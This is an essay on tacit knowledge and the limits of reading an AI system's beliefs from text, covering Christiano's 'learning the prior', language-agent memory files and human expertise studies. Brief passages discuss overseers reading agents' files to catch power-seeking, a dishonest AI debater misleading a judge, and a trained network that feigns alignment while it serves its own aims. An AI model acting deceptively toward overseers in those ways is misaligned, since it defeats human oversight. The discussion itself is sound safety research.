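# Tacit Knowledge and the Limits of Reading an AI System's Beliefs in Natural Language

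## What would it mean to keep an AI system's knowledge in readable text?

An AI system has natural-language transparency if people can learn what it believes, and why it acts as it does, by reading sentences it stores or produces. Many hopes for overseeing AI systems depend on this to some degree. If a system's knowledge were stored in ordinary sentences, a supervisor could look up what the system takes to be true, then find and correct anything false or dangerous.

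Critics argue that readable text would leave out some of what an AI system uses, for two reasons. First, some knowledge is tacit, meaning that its holder can use it but cannot fully state it. Someone who tells similar dog breeds apart at a glance may be unable to list the features they rely on, and a written description may not give a beginner the same skill. Second, a system that has learned from far more data than any person could read may have concepts that don't match ours (an ontology mismatch) and that have no short English expression.

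### Weights, activations and the text belief store

Most of what a present-day AI system has learned is stored in a neural network. The network turns its input, such as the pixels of a picture or the pieces of a sentence, into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the result. The weights start random. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's output with the right answer and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After training, the weights stay fixed, and whatever the network has learned about dogs or grammar is spread across them. An activation is the list of numbers the network computes at one point while it processes an input, so it changes with every input.

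Anyone who has a network's files can print them out, but the printout is close to useless. *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) gives two reasons. The first is that a network has a vast number of weights, and individual weights do not correspond to individual things in the world. The second is that one unit in the network often represents several unrelated things, which researchers call superposition. A unit might respond to both dogs and cars, and because the two seldom matter at the same moment, later layers can still distinguish them. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks from the inside, have tools that recover some of this content, but no tool turns the whole of a large network into statements that a person could check.

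One way around the problem is a text belief store, a body of sentences that holds a system's knowledge and that the system consults when it answers or acts. Some language agents, which are programs built around a large language model, already work this way. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe the agents that Park and colleagues placed in a simulated town called Smallville in 2023. Each agent had a file of English sentences recording what it had observed. The language model scored these memories for importance, selected the ones relevant to the moment, added general conclusions to the file, and used the file to plan the agent's day. One agent, Sam Moore, began a day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it canvassing. A person could read his file to find out why he was knocking on doors.

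The two philosophers think that keeping an AI system's knowledge in readable text would make it a good deal safer. Overseers could spot an agent that was planning to gain power and switch it off, and a less capable AI system could do the reading for them. For this reason, in the more cautious of their two worked examples, they lower the probability that power-seeking by AI systems, once under way, would grow until it permanently disempowered humanity from 0.4 to 0.2. They present these figures as illustrative.

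Yet the file holds only a small part of what such an agent knows. If it contains the goal of organising a Valentine's Day party, it doesn't need to explain what a party is or why guests want notice. The language model supplies that knowledge from its weights, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that these processes stay unreadable, just as the firing of neurons is unreadable in a person. They also expect language agents to struggle with tasks that call for know-how or experimentation. They suggest attaching modules that learn narrow tasks by trial and error, but this would store the knowledge in weights rather than in readable text.

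### Learning the prior

A more ambitious plan would put everything worth learning from a body of data into text. In 2020, Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a procedure for this called "learning the prior". A prior is what a learner expects before it has seen any data. Neural networks have priors of a sort, since their design and training make some patterns easier to learn than others, but these may not resemble what a sensible person would expect. Christiano wanted to replace them with human expectations.

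The proposal also addresses the difficulty of checking knowledge that has no argument behind it. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano, gave an example on AXRP (2021), a podcast about research on AI risk. Someone may be convinced that a physics problem is easier to solve with conservation of energy than by analysing forces. Their only reason is that the approach worked on many earlier problems. To check this conviction, a supervisor would have to go back through those problems, and then do the same for the next conviction. Under Christiano's scheme, a search goes through the data once and produces a text that captures the lessons, which people can then consult. Barnes calls this imitative generalisation because the resulting machine imitates how people apply what they have read to new cases.

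Her worked example, set out by Barnes (2021) in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, concerns photographs of dogs. There is a labelled set, D, in which every husky happens to stand on snow. There is a second set, D′, without labels, in which some huskies stand on grass. The people available to label D′ know what dogs are but not the names of the breeds, and no guidebook exists. A network trained on D in the usual way may settle on the rule that white pixels in the lower half of the picture mean "husky". The rule fits D perfectly well, and it fails on grass. The scheme would proceed like this:

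1. Take a candidate text, z, with instructions for every breed. One line might be "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf".
2. Ask people how plausible z is, before they look at any of the data.
3. Show people one photograph from D at a time and ask how probable each label is, assuming that z is true.
4. Revise z and repeat, keeping the text with the best score. Call the winner z*.
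5. Give z* to people, have them label a random sample of D′, and train a network to imitate their labels on the rest.

No workforce could answer that many questions, so networks learn to imitate people's answers in steps 2 and 3. Barnes also expects people to compare two candidate texts, or two examples, and say which is more likely, since few could give a sensible probability for either one.

The score in step 4 is

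score(z) = log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

P(z) is the prior, the probability that people give to z before seeing the data. P(y | x, z) is the likelihood, here the probability that a person who takes z as true gives to the correct label y when looking at photograph x. The sum runs over every labelled pair (x, y) in D. Logarithms of probabilities are never above zero, so a better text has a score closer to zero. The formula follows from Bayes's theorem, by which the probability of z given the data is proportional to P(z) times the probability of the data given z. If the examples are independent once z is fixed, taking logarithms and dropping the constant gives the formula above. So z* is the text that people would judge most probable if they could study all of D themselves. Christiano also wanted z to be able to express uncertainty, for instance by stating that a quantity lies somewhere between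 2 and 3. The first term then becomes a penalty for straying from what people believed at the outset.

Some invented numbers show how the husky gets the correct label. Suppose D contains 100 huskies, and people give the correct label a probability of 0.9 on each of them whether they follow the wolf description or the snow rule. The second term is then about −10.5 for both texts, so the data fit both equally well. But people who know roughly what a breed is might give the wolf description a prior probability of one in a hundred and the snow rule one in a hundred thousand. The first terms are then −4.6 and −11.5, and the totals are −15.1 and −22.0, so the wolf description scores higher. When the labellers later see a husky on grass, they read about fur and wolves and label it correctly. The network trained in step 5 only has to copy people on the kind of pictures it will later be given, so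 it never has to generalize from snow to grass by itself.

### What happens when the skill does not fit

All of this assumes that some text exists from which people can label dogs well. Barnes doubts this even for her own example. She writes that explaining how to recognise a breed is probably much harder than teaching someone with pictures, and that people who look for features named in a text may do worse than people who rely on unconscious pattern-matching. She would add diagrams, but these may not help when a network has learned things people have no intuition for, and she mentions protein folding as an example. On AXRP she discussed AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes, and said that representing its knowledge as text would be "horribly inefficient" and would leave the human reader with no idea what was going on.

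Suppose that readers of the best possible description give the correct label a probability of 0.9 every time, while a network trained directly on the pictures gives it 0.99. The difference in natural log probability is about 0.095 per picture, or roughly 953 over 10,000 pictures. Another candidate for z is an instruction to run that network and copy its answer, which any labeller can follow. The instruction beats the best description by 953 on the second term of the score, which measures fit to the labels. The first term, which measures plausibility, does not grow as data accumulate, so people would have to find the instruction less plausible than the description by a factor of around 10⁴¹⁴ for the description to score higher. Barnes raised this candidate herself. It gets everything right on the training set, but the overseers still have to trust a black box. She hoped for some way of representing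 knowledge under which a text that exposes more of the network's structure would always outscore one that merely defers to it, and said that neither she nor Christiano yet had a version of the scheme that seemed workable.

The designers must therefore either keep z in plain sentences and accept worse predictions, or let z take another form. Barnes explores letting z be a neural network with written notes attached, so that one note labels a detector for pointed ears and another a detector for fluffy coats. She asks the reader to imagine a blind person labelling the photographs. With text alone, that person would need an enormous set of instructions for going through each picture pixel by pixel and calculating where the edges are. With a network whose detectors are labelled, the same person could note that fur, ears and tail are all present.

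The notes need checking, and the score exposes some of the errors. If a boat detector has the note "pointed ears", people who rely on the note will mislabel dogs and the score will fall. A snow detector with the note "husky" is harder to catch because it works perfectly on D, so catching it depends on the prior. A person looking at the structure would see that the supposed husky detector uses no information about ears, coat or tail, and should find that implausible. Barnes points out that the scheme is now close to microscope AI, a proposal by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah in which people train a network, study what it has learned and use that knowledge themselves, without ever deploying the network. Both plans need an object that people can understand and that contains everything the network knows. It is not known whether such an object exists for a given network.

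### Does z stay readable?

A reader of Christiano's proposal worried that heavy optimisation would fill z with odd patterns that no person would write but that happened to help the networks. Christiano replied that z's only use is to help a human make predictions. The networks learn to copy what a person would conclude from z, and they aren't trained to classify the dogs correctly by any other route. Gibberish would not help a person, so it would not raise the score. He concluded that z must remain readable by people, either alone or with AI assistance.

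This seems to be the right answer to the worry about gibberish, at least so long as the networks copy people accurately on whatever strange texts the search turns up. But a text can pass Christiano's test because people can follow it, even if they don't come to understand what the system believes. Barnes's blind labeller, for example, could carry out pixel arithmetic line by line and get the right answer without learning anything about dogs. The test also relies heavily on its allowance for AI assistance. Christiano allowed that z might have to be many orders of magnitude larger than the network, in which case nobody could write it out. Another model would produce passages of z on request, and people would work with z through assistants that break a question into parts, or through a debate in which two AI systems argue and cite passages while a person judges.

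*Notes on Learning the Prior*, a long 2022 review of the scheme, traces the problem to that arrangement. It observes that a person predicting the label of one photograph needs only the few lines of z about similar dogs, which a search tool could find, but a person judging P(z) has to consider all of z. Read literally, P(z) is the probability that every statement in z is true, so a single statement that is certainly false makes it zero. A thousand independent statements, each 99 per cent likely, have a joint probability of about 0.00004. Real statements depend on one another in complicated ways, so the true figure lies somewhere between that and the probability of a single statement. People can keep track of such dependence among only a handful of statements at a time.

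Many small judgments do not necessarily add up to a verdict on the whole. The review illustrates this with three claims about the roll of a four-sided die: the result is 1 or 2, the result is 1 or 3, and the result is 2 or 3. Any two of them are true together with probability one quarter, but all three can never be true together. If the third claim is replaced with "the result is 1", each pair still has probability one quarter, but now so do all three together. A supervisor who checked only the probability of each pair could not tell these cases apart, and a dishonest debater could cite the pairs as evidence that an impossible set of claims was possible. Similarly, people who read samples of a large text belief store may be unable to say whether the whole is credible, even if every sentence in it is legible.

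By then the scheme's own backers had changed their views about what form z would take. *Notes on Learning the Prior* reports that Christiano wrote about a year after his proposal that z would probably have to reflect the structure of the unreadable network itself, and that Geoffrey Irving, who devised the debate method, thought in 2022 that z would likely end up as weights. The review also leaves open a problem with the last step of the procedure. People would finally use a network trained to imitate readers of z*. Training rewards this network for answering as those readers would, which does not prove that it reaches its answers in the way z* describes. A network with aims of its own could give the same answers for as long as doing so served those aims.

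### Four reasons why something goes unsaid

If researchers tried and failed to write down AlphaFold's knowledge, they could not tell why from the failure alone. It could have at least four causes, which call for different remedies.

The holder of knowledge may lack access to it. A labeller who has learned from pictures may identify huskies correctly by the set of their ears without knowing that she relies on the ears. That fact is easy to put into words, and an observer could discover it by covering the ears in some of the photographs. The same can happen in a language model if information in its weights steers its behaviour but is not available when it composes an answer about itself. Such information is not a verbalizable representation, which is an internal state that a model can put into words when asked. Asking the model again will not reveal the information, but outside experiments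 or measurements may.

The knowledge may have too many pieces, even if each is easy to put into a sentence, as with the pixel rules for the blind labeller. Indexes, summaries and AI assistants all make it easier to find the relevant line, but judging the whole is still difficult.

The reader may lack the concept. Whether something is articulable, meaning that it can be stated well enough for a reader to apply it to new cases, always depends on who is speaking and who is reading. Barnes assumes labellers who are familiar with dogs, and grants that the task would be trickier in practice with people who had never seen one. An instruction can be as short as "looks quite like a wolf" only if the reader knows wolves. A network trained on proteins might rely on regularities that it represents compactly but that would each take pages to describe in English. This is the ontology mismatch of the second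 objection, and the natural remedies are to teach the reader the concept or to coin a word for it.

Finally, the knowledge may be a skill, such as keeping one's balance or recognizing a face, rather than a claim that can be true or false. A reader could understand every word of a complete and accurate account of how the skill works and still be unable to perform it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini have something similar in mind when they expect language agents to fall short on know-how. More text or a richer vocabulary does not supply the missing ability. People generally acquire it through practice on examples, as the network did.

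## Why might knowledge resist being put into sentences?

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, gave tacit knowledge its name. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he summed up his view by writing that we can know more than we can tell. His argument is about attention, and in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966) he explains it with the example of someone who uses a stick to feel their way in the dark. At first they notice the stick jerking against their palm. With practice they stop noticing the jerks and seem to feel the tip touching a wall. They still depend on the jerks, but they attend to the wall. Polanyi calls their awareness of the jerks subsidiary and their awareness of the wall focal. He thinks all skill and recognition work this way. A cyclist relies on muscle movements while attending to the ride, and someone who greets a friend relies on the features while attending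 to the face.

Polanyi (1962) argues in *Tacit Knowing* that people often cannot name the things they are only subsidiarily aware of, such as the features by which they recognise a face. The British police of the time pieced together likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 facial characteristics, but the result was still only one clue among others. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of his suspected accomplice and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking. Polanyi adds that people who attend to the parts lose the whole. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers can become unable to play, and the word "table" loses its meaning for anyone who says it twenty times while listening to the sound.

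Polanyi cites an experiment by Lazarus and McCleary in support. They briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave an electric shock after certain ones. People soon began to anticipate the shock when one of those syllables appeared, but could not say which syllables preceded it. This is good evidence that someone can lack access to what they know. But the experimenters chose the syllables, so they could have written down what people could not report. Polanyi notes that people could readily observe the syllables once somebody had identified them.

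Performers can lose their grasp of the whole when they attend to its parts while performing, but a coach can still film a pianist's hands and describe what they do. Polanyi accepts that studies of movement can identify some of the acts in a skill, which may help in training. He also accepts that studying the features of a familiar face separately deepens our understanding of it if we then put them back together, and that the damage from misplaced attention is hardly ever complete. Tsoukas (2002) later wrote that tacit knowledge cannot be captured or converted, only displayed in what we do, but Polanyi's own cases do not support a claim that strong.

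In his best example, the knowledge can be put into words, but the words do not help the rider. A cyclist who starts to tip must steer into a curve on the side of the fall, and the radius of the curve should be proportional to v²/a, where v is the speed and a is the angle of imbalance. Using the constant from textbook mechanics, a rider who travels at 5 metres per second and tips by 5 degrees needs a curve with a radius of about 29 metres, and at 10 degrees the radius is about half that. No one learns to ride by memorising this formula, because no one can measure the angle and do the division before hitting the ground. The formula is still correct, and a motor with a tilt sensor could apply it in time.

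Polanyi then concludes, much more broadly, that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge. For example, someone who has memorized a driving manual must still work out which lever each sentence refers to. If the manual explained that too, the reader would still have to work out how to apply the explanation. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had already built an argument on this difficulty.

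### Ryle's regress

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) attacked what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that a person who acts intelligently always considers a rule first and then follows it. On this view, a chef would have to recite the recipe inwardly before cooking. Ryle objected that a wit can make good jokes without being able to give a recipe for them, and that people reasoned well before Aristotle wrote down the rules of reasoning. These examples prove less than they seem to, because a skill that exists before anyone describes it can still be described later, as Aristotle did with reasoning.

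Ryle's main objection is that the legend leads to an infinite regress, because considering a rule is itself something a person can do well or badly. A man who sees someone drowning knows thousands of rules, and it would be silly for him to think of a cooking recipe. He has to pick a suitable rule, and according to the legend he can do that intelligently only by first considering a rule about picking rules. He must then fit the rule to the scene, and because every rule is general, none contains all the details of the case. A soldier who accepts all of Clausewitz's principles of war may still be a poor general. If picking and applying a rule each required a further rule, nobody could ever begin to act.

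The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes how philosophers who think skill is a kind of factual knowledge answer Ryle's regress argument. The argument assumes that people must consider a fact in order to use it, which Carl Ginet denied. Someone leaving a room uses their knowledge that the door opens when they turn the knob, but they needn't think about the knob at all. If stored knowledge can guide action directly, the regress never starts. Ryle may also have had a narrower target. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, he used "knowledge-that" in this argument to mean considering recipes or other instructions to guide one's actions.

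Ginet's answer does not work for a text belief store, which a system consults by definition. *Acting Automatically* (Hertzberg 2023) restates the regress for written instructions. To follow a leaflet about tightening a screw, a reader must know what a screw and a screwdriver are and how to use them. If that knowledge always had to come from another leaflet, the reader would need an endless series of them. Similarly, each Smallville agent's file could have included a sentence about how to choose memories, but the language model would still have had to apply it. Some part of any working system must therefore run without consulting text.

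This conclusion seems secure, but it doesn't settle whether people can describe the part that runs without text. A computer's processor uses its circuits to carry out instructions without looking up how, and its engineers have drawings of those circuits. Nor does the regress settle how large that part must be. It could be a simple mechanism for looking up and combining sentences, or a language model with billions of weights.

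### If know-how is factual knowledge, why can't people state it?

Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, argue that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. If they are right, one might expect every skill to have a sentence that states it. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* quotes their analysis, on which Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle only if there is some way of riding, w, such that she knows that w is a way for her to ride a bicycle. She must also know this "under a practical mode of presentation", which means roughly that she thinks of w in the way that someone able to act on it would.

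Stanley and Williamson add the extra condition to meet an obvious objection. Suppose an instructor points at a swimmer and tells a beginner that this is a way in which the beginner could swim too. The beginner believes it, and it is true, but a beginner who knew only this would still drown in deep water. With the extra condition, Stanley and Williamson can say that the beginner knows the fact only as an onlooker does.

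The extra condition may save the intellectualists' theory, but it means that accepting the sentence "that is a way to swim" is no longer enough to know how to swim. The instructor and the beginner both accept it, but only the instructor can swim. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that the condition does not save the theory, because if only swimmers can think of a stroke as "this way", intellectualists are not entitled to offer "this is a way for me to swim" as a statement of what swimmers know.

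Carlotta Pavese has tried to make practical modes of presentation less mysterious by comparing them to computer programs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a program breaks a task into the smallest operations that a given system can execute, so someone who represents swimming in this way can carry out every part of it. Her comparison fits the view that whether something can be put into words depends on the reader. "Multiply these two numbers" is a complete instruction for a machine with a multiplication circuit but useless to one that cannot multiply. Similarly, a coach can use "kick from the hip" as an instruction for someone who can already make that movement.

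The dispute about whether skill is factual knowledge therefore does not settle what people can write down. Intellectualists can accept that no sentence would teach a beginner to swim, and Ryle's followers can accept that physiologists might one day describe what every muscle does when a person swims.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, began studying tacit knowledge in the early 1970s by looking at how scientists learned to build a new type of laser, the TEA-laser. He thought the process was more like learning a language than gathering pieces of information. He later decided that his early work had not separated three kinds of tacit knowledge. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* distinguishes them by what stands in the way of putting them into words.

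Relational tacit knowledge goes unsaid for ordinary reasons, such as someone keeping a secret or an expert not realising what a learner needs to hear. Much of what the laser builders learned from one another was of this kind. Collins thinks people can easily make such knowledge explicit, at least a bit at a time.

Somatic tacit knowledge depends on what human bodies and brains are like. The usual example is balancing on a bicycle. Collins holds that science could in principle make such knowledge explicit, and he regards human experience of a skill as an accident of our bodies. He gives the example of cycling on the Moon, where weaker gravity would make a bicycle topple more slowly and give its rider longer to work out the turn.

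Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people draw on it as members. The Chicago Reference description of Collins's book gives as examples the rules of language and what cyclists need to know to find their way through traffic. Collins says that nobody can make this kind of knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", although he allows that some genius might yet explain how social life works. In his example of a master baker, a machine can take over much of the baker's work but cannot judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable.

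The three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to a learner. A stuck learner therefore cannot tell whether the teacher forgot to mention something or nobody could have said it.

Collins defines explicit knowledge broadly enough to include building a machine that does the job, on the grounds that no one would build a machine unless they could interpret and use it. This makes sense for a dough mixer whose designers chose every part. It fits a trained neural network badly, because people can use the network although nobody chose its weights. Even if the network has the skill, an overseer still has no description of that skill to read.

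Language models are also a difficult case for the collective category. They have learned a great deal about how people use language, largely from text, even though no one has written out all the rules. Collins would deny that this is knowledge, since in his view machines do not share our social life. But an overseer would still need to know how such a model will behave, whether or not its competence counts as knowledge.

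### Skills whose parts constrain one another

It is not obvious how a skill that no one can state could pass from one generation to the next. *The Cultural Transmission of Tacit Knowledge* (Miton and DeDeo, 2022) offers a mathematical model of how this could happen. The model treats a practice as a list of choices, called facets. In horse riding, one facet might be whether to lower or raise the hands when the horse moves in a certain way, and another whether to relax or straighten the back. The facets constrain one another. Lowered hands may go well with a relaxed back and badly with a straight one, and the rider feels the difference as ease or effort.

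Constraints can conflict. For example, facets A and B may work best with the same setting, and so may B and C, while A and C work best with opposite settings. No choice of settings satisfies all three constraints. Large networks contain many such conflicts, so they tend to have several good compromises and no perfect solution. Each stable compromise is a possible style of riding. Miton and DeDeo found roughly a dozen such compromises in a network of thirty facets.

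If the two settings of each facet are +1 and −1, a learner arrives at a whole pattern of settings, σ, with probability

P(σ) ∝ exp(β Σ rᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ + τ Σ tᵢσᵢ)

The number rᵢⱼ is the strength of the constraint between facets i and j. It is positive if the two facets should match and negative if they should differ, so the first sum is high when a pattern satisfies many strong constraints. The learner's sensitivity to the constraints is β. The second sum covers only the facets that a teacher corrects, where tᵢ is the setting the teacher wants and τ is the strength of the teacher's influence.

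In the main simulation the practice had thirty facets, and the teacher corrected only four, yet about 70 per cent of learners reproduced all thirty settings. Four two-way corrections, such as "Back straight!", reduce the possible patterns from about a billion (2³⁰) to about 67 million (2²⁶), and the learner settles the other facets by sensing what fits together. In networks of ten to a hundred facets, the teacher had to correct 10 to 15 per cent of the facets for at least half the learners to get everything right.

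In the model, about 20 per cent of learners made more than fifteen mistakes, and only 3 per cent made between three and nine. Miton and DeDeo compared them with simulated learners who copied each facet separately and made the same number of mistakes on average. Of these, 90 per cent made between three and nine mistakes, and about one in a thousand made none. So a class that learns a tacit skill should contain many excellent students, a minority of very bad ones and few in between. The very bad students have acquired bad habits that support one another, so correcting one habit alone would make the performance feel worse, and it may be better to start again. The model also predicts that traditions will stay stable for long periods and then change abruptly, and that people will hardly ever recover a lost practice.

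Miton and DeDeo do not test these predictions on records of real students. Their model suggests why a partial description of a skill can be nearly worthless, since one correct setting may help only in combination with the others. But someone who knew the whole practice could write it out as a row of thirty ones and zeros. The practice is tacit in the model because Miton and DeDeo assume that neither teacher nor learner knows the whole row. The constraints explain how people manage without a complete description, but they do not make one impossible.

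### Could a skill be impossible to write down?

In the Tsinghua University preprint *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Cheng (2026) claims that knowledge could resist being put into sentences. Cheng begins with a proof by contradiction. If human-readable rules could completely describe what a large language model (LLM) does, those rules would amount to an expert system, a type of program that engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and encoding their answers as if–then rules. But expert systems are weaker than language models, so no such rules can exist.

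The conclusion does not follow. The expert systems people built were weaker than today's language models, but the rules Cheng assumes would form one that nobody has built and that, by hypothesis, would do everything the model does. The failures of the 1980s are evidence that interviews do not extract enough of what specialists know, but they are weak evidence about rules obtained in some other way.

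Cheng's second argument concerns Cook Ding, a butcher in the *Zhuangzi*, a Chinese classic. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he applied, which depends on the previous angle of his wrist. Cheng argues that such knowledge is tacit because these variables change continuously and depend on each other, whereas language consists of separate symbols. The usual explanation is that there is too much to write down, but Cheng concludes that the obstacle is structural and that no amount of computing power would overcome it.

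Things that depend on each other can still be described in writing. In Newton's theory, each planet's acceleration depends on the positions of all the others, yet the equations fit on a page. Continuity is not a serious obstacle either, since written numbers can specify a wrist angle as precisely as any instrument could measure it. Even according to an earlier passage of the preprint, a thick enough manual could in theory describe Cook Ding's skill, and the task is impossible only in practice. Cheng later rejects this position.

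Language models are an awkward example for Cheng because they run on digital computers. A model's weights are a finite file of numbers, each with a fixed number of digits, and the program that uses them is a finite list of arithmetical steps. With the file, the program and a very long time, a clerk could work out the model's answer on paper, following a discrete rule at every step. If the model chooses its words partly at random, the clerk would also need the random numbers. Engineers therefore already have the whole skill written down and can copy it from one machine to another. This reply applies less directly to Cook Ding, since nobody has a file of his brain. But Cheng extends the thesis to robots that learn to handle objects, and their networks are also stored as digits.

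Cheng could object that the rules had to be readable by humans, and that a printout of the weights is not. This is true, but Cheng would then have to give up the structural claim, because the obstacle would be the length of the text and the limits of its readers. That is the sort of explanation Cheng wanted to replace. How short a readable description could be is a separate mathematical question.

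The preprint also appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that a model cannot explain itself. The theorem shows that if a consistent set of axioms covers basic arithmetic and a computer could list them, some true statements about arithmetic cannot be proved from them. It does not stop a system from containing a description of itself. Gödel's proof works by encoding the system's own formulas and proofs as numbers.

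### Which arguments apply to machines?

Polanyi's point about misplaced attention applies least to neural networks, because engineers can copy a network's activations while it runs and inspect them without disrupting its performance. The experiment with the nonsense syllables is more relevant, since it raises the possibility that a system might use information it cannot report. Researchers would need to test language models directly to find out whether they do this.

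Ryle's regress applies to any system that stores its beliefs as text. Its overseers need to understand both the stored sentences and the part of the system that selects and applies them. Two systems could store the same sentences and have the same goal of winning a local election, yet one might canvass voters while the other stuffed ballot boxes.

Collins's categories suggest different ways to find out what a model knows. If a model omits something because nobody asked, or because the people who wrote its training text took it for granted, a better question may be enough. If it has a skill like balancing on a bicycle, researchers may be able to work out the mechanism from outside, as physicists did for the bicycle. An instruction to be "reasonable" is harder because it relies on shared standards that no one has written out in full.

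Because a machine's weights are finite, any skill it has can be described in some way. But there may be no description that people can read and use, and the chances of finding one may differ greatly from skill to skill.

In Miton and DeDeo's model, four instructions can convey thirty settings only because the learner is subject to the same constraints as the teacher. A reader without those constraints could understand all four instructions and still not know the other twenty-six settings. An AI system might likewise store a few brief notes that produce complex behaviour when its own network processes them. Its overseers could understand every word of the notes without being able to predict what the system would do.

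## Are human experts really unable to say what they know?

Experiments on people support Polanyi's claim that we can know more than we can tell, but they also show that an outsider can often state what the expert cannot. The clearest example of this is chick sexing, which was long cited as a skill that can't be put into words.

### Chick sexing

Egg producers want to remove male chicks within hours of hatching, but the comb and other outward signs of sex take about a month to appear. A professional sexer therefore opens the chick's vent and examines a pinhead-sized bump, called the bead, for about half a second. The best sort about 1,000 chicks an hour and get more than 98 per cent right. Many say they have no idea how they decide. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, quotes a sexer whose colleague had told him, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

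Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the part that mattered in each of 18 published photographs. Biederman had puzzled over these photographs on and off for almost two decades without working out how males differed from females. Using Carlson's circles, the two psychologists saw that the male bead bulges outwards while the female bead is flat or hollow. They wrote a one-page sheet explaining where to look and comparing the male bead to a ball or watermelon, and the female bead to an upside-down pine tree.

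People with no experience sorted the photographs, spent about a minute reading the sheet, and sorted them again. Their accuracy rose from 60.5 to 84 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Five professionals with an average of 24 years' experience scored 72 per cent. A comparison group that sorted the photographs twice without the sheet did not improve. After reading the sheet, the beginners also tended to misjudge the same photographs as the professionals, and the correlation between the two groups' scores across the 18 photographs rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

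The result does not show that a minute's reading can replace years of practice. The photographs came from a catalogue of rare and difficult types, and a sexer can press on a live chick's bead to make it change shape, but not on a photograph. If each photograph is weighted by how common its type is, the professionals score 84.1 per cent, far below their accuracy at work, and the beginners score 89.8. Biederman and Shiffrar derived the rule from the same 18 photographs they used in the test, so the result doesn't show how well the sheet would work on new birds. The beginners also had not learned to hold a chick and open its vent, which takes considerable dexterity.

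Some of the professionals could also put part of the difference into words, describing males as "round" and females as "pointy". But none remembered seeing a simple diagram of it during training. They had learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked the results.

### What radiologists see in half a second

Some radiologists describe a similar feeling about mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen for breast cancer. One of the scientists who studied them told WBUR (2016) that they often say they "just know it's bad" when an image comes up. *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (Evans, Haygood and colleagues, 2016) tested this feeling in four experiments with 49 breast specialists. The radiologists saw each image for half a second and rated how normal it looked. In three of the experiments, they also clicked where an abnormality was most likely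 to be.

The usual score for such judgments is d′, which measures how well someone tells two kinds of image apart, regardless of any bias towards one answer. Guessing gives a d′ of zero. When 15 radiologists viewed single breasts, their d′ was 1.16, equivalent to about 72 per cent correct for someone without bias. Yet their clicks landed on the abnormality no more often than random clicks would have. When they viewed the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other, their d′ was still 0.59, or about 62 per cent correct. In the last experiment, radiologists beat chance even on small patches of tissue that did not contain the abnormality. Evans and colleagues concluded that the radiologists had detected a signal spread through the breast. The signal did not seem to be breast density, because the radiologists' ratings did not follow density.

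Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018), in *Finding cancer in mammograms*, doubted that radiologists detect a lump without knowing where it is. A click just outside a lump counts as a miss, even though the radiologist clearly had some idea of its position. In their experiment, 12 expert readers saw mammograms for a quarter of a second or a full second. After quarter-second views of dense breasts, where lumps are hard to see, about 11 per cent of the clicks that followed a correct detection landed on the lump, against 4.4 per cent expected by chance. With near misses included, the figures were 20 and 9 per cent.

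Lucky guesses can also look like detecting a lump without being able to locate it. Suppose a reader sees the lump in 20 of 40 abnormal images and says "lump" on one in five of the images where they see nothing. They will be right on 4 of the other 20 abnormal images but will usually click in the wrong place. In dense breasts, Carrigan and colleagues found no more such cases than guessing would produce.

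Their result is a good reason to doubt that radiologists detect lumps with no idea of where they are. But they used only distinct lumps, whereas Evans and colleagues also included tissue distortions, which have less definite boundaries. They also accept that their criticism barely applies to the healthy-breast result, since a healthy breast has no lump to locate.

The feeling is weak and inconsistent. *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* found that only 13 of 39 radiologists were consistent enough to meet the usual minimum standard when they rated the same mammograms twice. Agreement between radiologists was only 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect. More time does not seem to help much. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (Raat, Farr and colleagues, 2021) found no consistent difference between radiologists who had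 half a second and radiologists who could look for as long as they liked.

Observers have made some progress in explaining this feeling, which radiologists cannot explain themselves. Siviengphanom, Lewis and colleagues (2023), in *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression*, collected half-second ratings of 4,191 mammograms from 13 readers and averaged them. They computed 130 measures of brightness and texture for each image and trained a program to separate the quarter of images that the readers rated most abnormal from the quarter they rated least abnormal. Given one image from each group, the program would rank them correctly about 79 per cent of the time. The most useful measures described how spread out the brightness values were and how lopsided their distribution was. However, the analysis left out the middle half of the images, and its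 results are far from an instruction that a trainee could apply by eye.

### Asking the right question

The psychologist Arthur Reber tried to produce tacit knowledge in the laboratory. In his 1967 study, people memorised strings of letters that looked random but came from an artificial grammar. Such a grammar is a diagram of points joined by arrows, with a letter on each arrow, and any route from start to finish spells a permitted string. Only after people had memorised the strings did Reber tell them that the strings followed rules and ask them to judge whether new ones did too. They judged about 79 per cent correctly but could not state the rules. Abrams and Reber (1988) give the standard interpretation, that people learn unconsciously and that what they learn is abstract and rule-governed.

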